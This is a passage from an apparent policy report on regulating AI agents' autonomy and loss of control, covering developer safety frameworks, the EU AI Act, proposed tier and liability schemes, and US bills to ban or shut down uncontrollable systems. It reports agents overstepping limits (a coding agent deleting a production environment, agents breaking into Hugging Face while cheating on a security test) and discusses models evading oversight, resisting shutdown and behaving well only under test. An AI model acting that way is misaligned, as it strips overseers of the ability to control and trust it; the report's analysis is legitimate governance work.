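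The second version, in April 2025, replaced this category with "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the "high" level, which triggers stronger security, if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches "critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that level OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

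OpenAI moved self-replication, working autonomously over long periods, and the ability to undermine safeguards to a list of research topics. It promised to keep studying them but set no levels for them. An agent that can run a fraudulent business for a month but is not much use in AI research would have been close to the old autonomy category. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would have to catch it through another category or its general safety work.

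### Google DeepMind's levels for control

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, included an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented computers. In February 2025, the company replaced this level with two that concern human control more directly.

A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control if no safeguards were added. The company proposes having an automated system monitor the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level if the company can't rule out this danger even when it monitors the relevant outputs. The company had no settled response for the second level and described the safeguards as a matter for research.

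Of the three developers' thresholds, Google DeepMind's come closest to a controllability threshold because they depend on whether a particular kind of oversight still works. The company must be able to rule the danger out, even if tests haven't found the model misbehaving, but it decides for itself when it has done so.

Google DeepMind also has levels for AI research. In the February 2025 version, one covers a model that makes AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as by doubling its pace. A model that made progress three times faster for a year would probably cross that threshold and the upper one in Anthropic's 2025 policy. It would fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "critical" level, but could still reach that level if it counted as a superhuman research scientist. The developers use different baselines, so the comparison isn't exact, but the baselines don't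 differ enough to explain the gap between the thresholds.

### What is lost when developers redraw the line

All three developers dropped self-replication as a main threshold between October 2024 and April 2025. They did so because copying itself to a rented server may give a model little advantage if the developer's rivals have better models, while automated AI research could change every other risk at once. If a legislature had written the 2023 test into a statute, companies might still have to run it.

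A threshold matters most when a model is about to cross it, which is also when the developer has the most to lose by keeping it. Suppose a company publishes a limit of eight hours for unsupervised tasks, and its new model can do ten-hour tasks. If the company raises the limit to sixteen hours before release, the model complies. An outsider who sees only the new limit can't tell whether the company learned that ten-hour tasks are harmless or wanted the revenue.

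OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first check that the risk has changed and say so publicly. One company's restraint adds little safety if a careless competitor creates the danger anyway. But if every developer has such a clause, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their limits.

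Under SB 53, only the current version of a developer's framework is enforceable. A large developer that violates its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore mostly avoid penalties by changing a limit before exceeding it.

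The EU has more leverage. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a signatory must send the AI Office any update to its framework within five business days, and the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the framework contains. The AI Office could therefore accept that a provider followed its new sixteen-hour limit and still find the limit too high. To do that, it would need its own view of how much autonomy is acceptable, and it hasn't published one.

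### Whether the AI Act's definitions are enough for agents

The Commission's preliminary view is that the Act already covers AI agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems both apply. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*.

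That didn't satisfy Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture the actions an agent takes by itself (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and an action such as sending a payment is none of these in ordinary speech. But the list gives only examples, and the definition refers to outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent satisfies every element of the definition. They think the legislature deliberately left out the word "agent" so that it wouldn't have to amend the Act whenever engineers changed their designs.

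The Commission is probably right, then, that the Act covers agents. To work out which ones face its stricter duties, Nannini and colleagues sort common agents by what they do, and the resulting categories have little to do with autonomy. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk, though a recruiter may approve each step of its work. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software usually isn't, even though it may run all night, and its main duty under the Act concerns transparency.

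*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the incident to misconfigured access permissions. On either account, an agent could destroy something important without anyone stopping it, and its intended purpose would normally keep it out of the Act's high-risk class.

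Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would classify more agents as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses clearly and consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other documents made such uses foreseeable. A company could not, for example, sell an agent for every office task, including hiring, and then deny responsibility in the small print. The classification would still not depend on how much the agent does unsupervised.

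Gardhouse and colleagues object mainly that the duties assume a kind of control that may not be possible with agents. Article 14 requires a high-risk system to let people understand its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. But overseers can't easily tell when to stop an agent in a situation nobody anticipated, and an agent that has already sent a hundred rejection letters has no safe state to return to.

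They also find a gap between the duties of the company that sells a high-risk agent and those of the company that uses it. The seller must design the agent for oversight and specify any measures the user should take. The user must assign competent people, monitor the agent and follow the instructions, but on their reading it has no clear duty to carry out complex oversight measures. That reading is open to challenge, because if the instructions require a person to watch the queue whenever a recruitment agent is running, an employer that leaves it unattended overnight isn't following them. The gap is more serious when the instructions are vague, and the seller may have to write them without knowing enough about another company's underlying model.

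*AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches a stricter conclusion from the same provisions. An agent can change its behaviour after sale as it accumulates memory and reacts to feedback. A provider that can't trace those changes can't tell whether the agent has been substantially modified and needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the Act already contains something like a controllability threshold, although no article states it and no court has tested the argument. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies have some time to build better logs.

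Osmond and Jego (2026) make a more radical criticism of the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". They argue in *Mind the Gap* that autonomy isn't a scale. On their account, an agent differs from a chatbot because engineers have put a model in a loop where it plans, acts through tools, observes the result and continues. A small, old model in such a loop, with permission to change a database, is more of an agent than the largest model answering single questions. This is a good argument against relying on training compute, since adding the loop uses none.

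Osmond and Jego go too far when they reject levels altogether. The operator of a model running in a loop can still choose whether it asks for approval before every action, only before payments above €500, or never, and these settings carry very different risks. They also claim that every intermediate step is inherently unforeseeable to the developer. The exact sequence may be unforeseeable, but an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it through that connection. Lawmakers could therefore regulate an agent's permissions without predicting each step.

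Until the high-risk duties apply, preventing loss of control falls largely to the companies that provide the underlying models, whose duties the AI Office can already enforce. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain what those companies must do about foreseeable uses of their models in agents, and what an adequate plan against loss of control would contain. They also ask who is responsible when several agents cause harm together even though no single model's output is harmful. For example, an insurer's claims agent and a hospital's billing agent might keep correcting each other's records until a patient's authorisation disappears. The Code identifies interactions between AI systems as a possible danger, but it doesn't specify whether either model's provider would have to prevent such a failure.

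## Proposed tiers for AI agents and general-purpose systems

Under the laws on frontier models, developers decide how much autonomy is too much. Campaigners and scholars have proposed schemes that would classify AI systems in law partly by their autonomy or by human control over them. None of them has been enacted. The schemes differ mostly in the criterion they use: an agent's abilities, the decisions its user keeps, or whether anyone is accountable for it.

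### The Future of Life Institute's five tiers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, set out a detailed scheme in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). AGI normally stands for artificial general intelligence. The Institute treats the letters as a reminder of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sorts systems by how many of these properties are strong:

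- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions "without significant human oversight or intervention". Self-driving cars and trading bots pass this test, but OpenAI's GPT-4 doesn't.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 passes. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, doesn't.
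- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 pass, but GPT-4 doesn't.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: safety audits by national authorities |
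| 2 | Two | Registration | Quantitative guarantee: an approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: a certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training, or over 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In tier 1, auditors try to make the system misbehave, both with and without access to its internals, and then give an opinion. Tier 2 requires an upper bound on the failure rate, which is much harder to produce. If a system completes 3,000 realistic test runs without a failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand runs. A bound of one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, so for rare disasters the developer also needs an argument about how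 the system works.

A tier 3 developer would have to prove that people can control the system, that nobody can remove its kill switch, and that it will never resist being turned off. The proof would also have to cover cybersecurity and resistance to malicious use. Tier 4 would cap computation at ten times California's training threshold and a hundred times the EU's, regardless of the three properties. The cap would stay until governments agreed internationally to lift it.

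Counting properties is simple, but it groups some systems oddly. The Institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns board games and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts it in tier 2 with o3, so its developer would have to calculate the risk of major harm from a program that plays games. A mediocre trading bot is strong only in autonomy, so it stays in tier 1 even if it controls €10 billion. The voluntary ARC framework has the opposite problem. Its top score alone decides the tier, so one high score can place a system in too high a tier.

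### A coding agent in tier 3

Suppose a programmer describes a new feature to a 2026 coding agent, which writes, tests and deploys the code overnight. The agent has strong autonomy because it completes many steps without oversight. The general-purpose model inside it has strong generality. The Institute credited o3 with strong intelligence in February 2025, so a good 2026 model should qualify too. With all three properties, the agent belongs in tier 3, the Institute's tier for AGI, although few of its users would call it AGI.

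An agent built to write software would move to tier 2 as a narrow product if it refused every other kind of work. Its developer would have a poor case for calling it narrow if it also drafted contracts and booked flights on request.

The developer would have needed approval before training the model, when nobody could yet test how well it worked on its own. To sell the agent, the developer would then need the formal proof. Probably no one can supply one for a large neural network. The Institute hopes instead that AI systems will soon write programs that contain what a network has learned and come with proofs.

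Until somebody manages this, tier 3 is in effect a ban on deployment, although it is described in the scheme as a safety standard. The Institute would probably accept a ban on AGI, since it says "we have no idea how to control it", but the ban would also take ordinary coding agents off the market.

The developer could avoid tier 3 by removing one of the properties. If a programmer had to approve each change, the agent would arguably no longer have strong autonomy, and the developer would have to provide a number instead of a proof. This is a useful incentive to keep people involved, but it fails if the customer can turn approvals off, because changing that setting moves the same product between tiers 2 and 3. The Institute's test is based on what the system is "able to perform", which leaves unclear whether an ability that depends on a setting counts.

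### Aguirre's liability version

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay last revised in March 2025, makes a personal case against building AGI or superintelligence. It uses the same three properties and nearly the same tiers, but it also accounts for how easily a system's settings can be changed. Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details* defines autonomy as strong if the system can work without significant oversight or "can easily be made to" do so. The coding agent therefore stays in tier 3 even with its approvals switched on.

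But his tier 3 is easier to satisfy. It requires a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level and that the system meets specifications such as controllability and alignment with human values. A developer could in principle support that case with tests, monitoring and limits on the agent's access, without a mathematical proof. Whether tier 3 amounts to a ban would then depend on how low the authorities set the acceptable risk.

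New licensing rules take years, so Aguirre would have legislatures change liability law first. Developers and operators of systems with all three properties would face strict, joint and several liability. An injured person could recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible, without having to show that anyone had been careless. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop dangerous training or use.

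A company could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a safe harbour by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, used little computation, or is safe and controllable. Credible estimates would be enough for the computation safe harbour, but the others would require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

The coding agent shows how strict liability differs from the Institute's tiers. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's database, causing a loss of €2 million. Today the customer might have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the agent deleted the database. Under strict liability, the customer would only have to prove that the agent caused the loss. The developer could keep selling the agent but would have to pay for such losses, so it might make the agent ask before deleting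 anything.

Liability adds little deterrence once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A start-up worth €50 million has little more to fear from a €1 billion disaster than from a €50 million one. *How to not build AGI* accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm to the public. Its author, Aguirre, wants liability mainly as a stopgap until complying with regulation becomes the safe harbour.

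### Agents that nobody should build

The schemes described so far let a developer earn permission with good enough evidence. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued that no test can provide such evidence for agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. An agent trained to maximise a reward has a reason to stop humans from withholding that reward if it gets the opportunity.

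Testing a very capable agent is dangerous if the test gives it a real opportunity to misbehave, and uninformative otherwise, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave well. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The argument depends on whether a test can be realistic enough to fool the agent and still safe enough to run. If inspectors could read an agent's plans from the model's internals, its good behaviour in a test would matter less, and the case for a flat ban would weaken. A practical drawback of the proposal is that a regulator that can't safely test an agent has to judge from training resources whether it is "sufficiently capable", which brings back a proxy such as compute.

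Margaret Mitchell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more ordinary harms in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They found that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, however capable the agent is. For example, even a mediocre agent can leak a company's passwords if it has them. Their argument is strong for agents that act on the open internet and weaker for those that can't affect anything outside a test environment.

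In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang agree that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They would still consider it in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a human's corrections make the result worse.

### Five user roles and a certificate

Feng and colleagues name their five levels, one for each version of their research agent, after the user's role.

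1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and carries most of it out. The agent suggests search terms or completes a line of code, but acts only when the user asks.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for advice, for instance about which literature to explore. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
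4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take an action that requires consent.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch.

These levels don't measure danger or controllability. An agent that can edit a hospital's records but asks before each change is less autonomous, and far more dangerous, than one that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator. Even at level 5, the user can stop the agent, though only by shutting everything down.

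Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

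Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so that it applies to the agent as people use it. A developer that added a tool for editing databases would have to renew the certificate, though the issuing body could process minor updates quickly. Renewals could mean a lot of paperwork, since a developer that changes its model every month would need twelve a year.

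Other agents could read the certificate too. A hospital's billing agent could check whether an insurer's agent is certified to settle a claim alone, or whether to expect to wait for a person. But a certificate doesn't impose legal duties by itself. A legislature would have to add them, perhaps by limiting agents that deny medical treatment to level 4.

Level 4 would then depend on how carefully users approve actions. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop users from approving actions without thinking, and how to detect a misaligned agent that gradually gets a bored user to accept riskier ones. They also criticise developers' safety frameworks for testing only whether a model can finish a task alone. An agent that needs a single click of approval to earn money would fail such a test, yet with a user willing to click, it poses much the same risk as an agent that can earn money unaided.

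### Moving liability from the user to the developer

In *Levels of Autonomy*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) wanted a scale for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm, and took the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as their model. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) develops their paper's idea into five levels, which depend on how broad the agent's work is, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to the outside world.

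Users would bear most of the responsibility while they are clearly in charge. As they lose control, responsibility would shift to the developer, which here includes everyone who built the model or the software around it. The brief is inconsistent about where this shift begins, which matters to companies selling level 3 agents. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift at level 3, but in its main text, it stays with the user at levels 1 to 3 and liability shifts at levels 4 and 5.

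Interface suggests that strict liability might suit level 5, where an agent has very open-ended access and people have few chances to intervene. Whether it suits level 4 would depend on built-in checks, such as sign-off for transactions. Victims might also first claim from an insurer, which would then recover the money from whoever could have prevented the harm.

The comparison with cars is weaker than the brief suggests. The UK's 2024 Act doesn't use numbered levels, although Interface describes the country's vehicle laws as using levels of autonomy. More importantly, the Act protects users only once the government has authorised the car. Interface acknowledges that agents have no such approval, so users have to choose them more carefully. It also concedes that there is little evidence on how well the Act's liability rules work.

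Users could also exploit a simple rule of "less control, less liability." If an insurer moves its claims agent from version (a), in which a handler checks every draft, to version (c), in which nobody does, it has less control over each decision. The rule would reward the insurer for removing the handler by shifting liability to a developer that had no say in the change. Interface recognizes this danger and would keep users responsible for deciding to deploy an agent and for overseeing it.

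Interface hopes that the prospect of liability will encourage developers to add approval steps and audit trails. But if an approval step also leaves the user in charge, a developer may be tempted to shift the blame by asking the user to approve something the user can't judge. Car makers have a similar reason to call a system level 2.

*Acting with AI* (2026) classifies harms by how the person and the agent were working together, rather than by the agent's level of autonomy. Its three categories are pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". Ordinary law on defective products and warnings would govern tool use. For collaborative planning, courts would apply the test they use for independent contractors, which is based on how much control the client had. One agent could fall into all three categories in an afternoon, so a court would classify the harmful episode rather than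 the product. This approach is fairer after an accident, but regulators would have nothing to check beforehand.

### Harvard's dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center took their categories from medieval English law on animals. Their framework classifies an agent by how dangerous it is and by its "domesticity", or how well it responds to a responsible owner. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* gives an example of each combination.

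| | Responds to an owner | Has no effective owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties somebody's crypto wallet |

Harvard researchers compare AI agents to animals, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. The law can deal with Pomeranians by making their owners pay for damage. Pit bulls also have owners but need closer regulation. Foxes and wolves have no owners, and medieval communities tolerated foxes but killed wolves. The researchers don't necessarily want to eliminate every AI wolf, but they want regulation to keep dangerous, ownerless agents away from anything important.

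The framework covers agents that a scale of user roles misses because they have no user whose role anyone could grade. Someone may start an agent, forget about it and leave it running. Or an agent may pass its work through thousands of others until nobody can trace an action back to a person.

However, domesticity combines whether anyone can control an agent with whether anyone must answer for it, and these questions can have different answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Harvard Magazine treats this as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents were beyond their developer's control, but everyone knew whose they were. A victim could sue OpenAI, though that would not have stopped the attack. Conversely, an agent released anonymously might obey a stop command that anyone can send, even though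 no one could be held responsible for it.

A law would work better if it addressed the two questions separately. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities, which would help with accountability. An agent that has escaped its owner is unlikely to carry an accurate tag, so the tags would work best if banks and cloud companies refused to deal with untagged agents. For agents that nobody can trace, he suggests treating the agent somewhat like a corporation that people can sue. Someone would still have to pay the damages, perhaps through an industry-funded insurance pool.

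### Singapore's limits on permissions

Singapore's government published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It uses limits instead of tiers. It asks organisations to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to choose the points at which a person must approve an action. The €500 limit in version (b) of the claims agent is a restriction of this kind.

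The 2026 guidance is more practical than Singapore's general AI framework of 2020, which used the label "human-out-of-the-loop" for systems that nobody can override. Osmond and Jego criticised that label for implying that the AI has "full control", when a developer has decided which actions to allow. The 2026 guidance addresses those decisions directly, but it isn't legally binding.

### The claims agent in two schemes

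The Institute's tiers and the five user roles classify the insurer's claims agent quite differently. The table assumes that the agent handles only claims, so it isn't general, and that it decides them as well as an experienced handler would.

| Version | Future of Life Institute | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Handler checks every draft | Tier 1 or 2 | Level 4, or closer to 2 if the handler often rewrites drafts |
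| (b) Agent settles claims up to €500 alone | Tier 2 | Level 5 for those claims, 4 for the rest |
| (c) Agent decides every claim | Tier 2 | Level 5 |

Version (a) is in tier 1 if the regulator accepts the handler's check as significant oversight, and in tier 2 if it classifies the agent by what it could do unaided. Aguirre's wording would put all three versions in tier 2, because the insurer can easily remove the handler. If a regulator classified the general-purpose model inside the agent, all three would probably be in tier 3.

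An insurer that has paid for a tier 2 assessment can therefore move from (b) to (c) without changing tier, even though its handlers would no longer see the largest claims. With a level 4 certificate, it would be in breach as soon as the agent decided a claim alone, because the certificate depends on what the insurer permits the agent to do.

The Institute's scheme is better at dealing with claims that go wrong. Tier 2 requires evidence that the risk of major harm is low, so somebody has to estimate how often the agent wrongly refuses urgent surgery. A certificate, by contrast, can be accurate even if the agent wrongly refuses surgery every week. The two schemes would work better together, because the certificate would specify who decides and the risk assessment would show whether that arrangement is safe.

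### Whether any scale can capture autonomy

Osmond and Jego would reject both columns of that table. They think running a model in a loop with tools makes it an agent, and a developer either builds that loop or doesn't. A scale from "fully manual" to "fully autonomous" treats a chatbot and an agent as if they differed only in how much human oversight they have. They think this leads regulators to examine the wrong things, and would have them examine the program that runs the loop, its permissions and the barriers around it, all of which an auditor can check.

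They are right that adding the loop is a sharp change, and a law could use it as an entry condition. But the loop is too broad to serve as the complete test, because a thermostat also measures, acts and measures again. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) names properties such as persistence, pursuit of goals and operation in open environments. It finds precedents for each in older systems, but describes their combination in a single general-purpose system as new. This favours a scheme that looks at several properties together, as the Institute's does.

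The research agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is the best reply to the objection. Three of its five versions, those with the user as consultant, approver or observer, could plausibly run on the same loop, but they differ in where the program has to wait for a person.

Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the execution of a command. This can be measured as the share of commands that a person confirms. If an agent executes 200 commands in a night, a person might confirm all of them, 20, or none, and an auditor could calculate the share from the logs. The measure needs some weighting, since one confirmation before the agent deletes a database matters more than 199 before it opens files.

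A single number may still be too crude. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024), Zittrain compares agents to dials that people can turn from 0 towards 11. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes three separate scales: how rigidly an agent holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. An agent in critical infrastructure might need a high score for persistence and low scores on the other two, a difference that an average would hide.

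Boddy and Joseph propose measuring an agent's traits from the model's internal activity. Engineers would train a probe, a simple statistical tool, to recognise the pattern of activity that goes with a trait such as persistence. A second probe would supply a direction in which to shift that activity, and a controller would keep adjusting the shift until the reading reached a chosen value between −1 and 1. Regulators could then set a maximum reading for each industry and an overall ceiling to prevent disasters. This method would be harder to cheat than a test of the agent's answers, which an agent could pass by behaving well only for its examiners.

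Boddy and Joseph's method is still a proposal, and they say it needs testing. The earlier work it builds on used probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. An agent's persistence over a week of work may be harder to detect this way. Even a perfect reading would describe only the agent's tendencies, and the damage an agent can do also depends on its permissions. A stubborn agent with read-only access can do less damage to a database than a compliant one with permission to delete it.

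Osmond and Jego also make a narrower objection that is harder to answer, which is that a law that starts at level 4 of a scale creates a safe harbour for everything at level 3. On the scale they criticise, level 3 already includes a model that plans and acts through tools. Interface's main text has the same weakness, because it leaves level 3 with the user however much damage the agent could do. A legislature could avoid this by applying the stricter class to any agent with permission to make payments or delete records, and using levels only to decide how much supervision that agent needs.

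## Bills to ban or shut down systems that cannot be controlled

A law can also address loss of control directly by banning systems that can escape their operators, letting the government intervene once a system has escaped, or requiring developers to keep a working off-switch. Four bills in the US Congress combine these measures in different ways. None had become law by early December 2026.

### The four bills and their status

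The oldest of these bills is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would require developers to take part in government testing of their largest models. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Senate had not debated it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require an off-switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it. PolicyRisk lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model. There appears to be no public record of a vote on it.

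Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to ban the technology outright. It was introduced in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493 and in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Both versions were still in committee after the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A British bill has the same aim, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

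All four American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers. That helps supporters of a ban, but President Trump opposes a ban and could veto it.

| Bill | Who is covered | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Training compute | Energy secretary | Government testing, and no release for developers that refuse |
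| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone for the ban; models from 10^25 operations for the pause | A forbidden capability, or training compute | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban, destruction of the system, prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million from models that used over $100 million of computing | A missing off-switch, or an incident | Homeland Security secretary | Fines, or an order to restrict or shut down the model |
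| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | An incident, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | A report within 72 hours, or a suspension |

### A ban on the capability to escape control

Sanders and Casar narrowed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed humans across "most domains". Under both descriptions, the ban also covers a system that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing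 the federal government.

The change matters for models already on sale because the earlier wording might have banned GPT-6 Astra on its launch day. OpenAI released the model on the day of the first announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People often use that term for a system that matches humans at a broad range of tasks.

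The later wording is less likely to cover existing models, but it doesn't specify which humans a system has to exceed. Suppose a regulator tests a model in 20 fields, and the model beats a typical adult in 17 of them but the best specialist in only four. The model would be superintelligent by the first standard but fall well short of the second. The choice of standard could determine whether a developer faces prison.

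The disempowerment test describes the danger well, but it is subject to the problem that Cohen, Kolt and colleagues raised about testing very capable agents safely. A regulator would have to infer a system's ability to disempower people from its lesser abilities.

The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify a system's own functions. Regulators could test for all three, but the last two could cover many existing products. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, and an agent that edits its own instruction file has, in a sense, modified its functions.

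Casar told reporters that the bill targets something more serious, "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A ban on that process would be much easier to defend than a ban on any capacity for self-modification. Similarly, the deception test would catch fewer harmless products if it covered only models that deceive their own developers or operators without being instructed to.

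### Subverting a shutdown command

The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Sanders and Casar give subverting shutdown commands as an example. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also includes systems with this ability in the ban itself. A developer that finds the ability in a finished model could repair the model and keep it under the removal approach, but might already have committed an offence under the ban.

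An agent that can manage a computer can stop programs, edit scripts and change passwords, so it also has the skill to disable a script that shuts it down. A developer could hardly remove that skill without making the agent useless for computer work.

Removing the permission is much easier than removing the skill. The developer can run the shutdown script on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The agent still knows how to disable such a script but cannot disable this one. A ban on the skill would cover this agent despite the safeguard, whereas a ban on agents that can subvert their own shutdown would not. The second ban would still cover an agent whose operator had carelessly given it access to its shutdown script.

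An agent's tendency to resist shutdown also matters, and American legislators could borrow the distinction between capabilities and tendencies from the EU's Code of Practice.

### Prison and the end of the company

A person who recklessly breaches certain provisions of the Sanders-Casar bill could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

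The requirement of recklessness gives developers some protection. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a developer can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. Nobody should therefore go to prison because a model's abilities honestly surprised its developer. But a developer that trained a larger model after its own staff had warned of escape attempts would have a much weaker defence.

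The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The analogy is reasonable for the scale of harm they fear but poor for the evidence available, because inspectors can measure uranium enrichment and no comparable measurement exists for superintelligence. Prosecutors might therefore hesitate to use the harshest penalties except in an obvious case, which could come after the damage is done.

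The sponsors would have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone builds. This would work if regulators discovered the system while it was still under control. If a system could disempower humanity, the government couldn't count on destroying it later, so the ban needs a rule that applies before training finishes.

### The pause at 10^25 operations

That earlier rule is the bill's pause on advanced AI development, which would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses and a tenth of California's. The new department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year. The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that hadn't yet been released.

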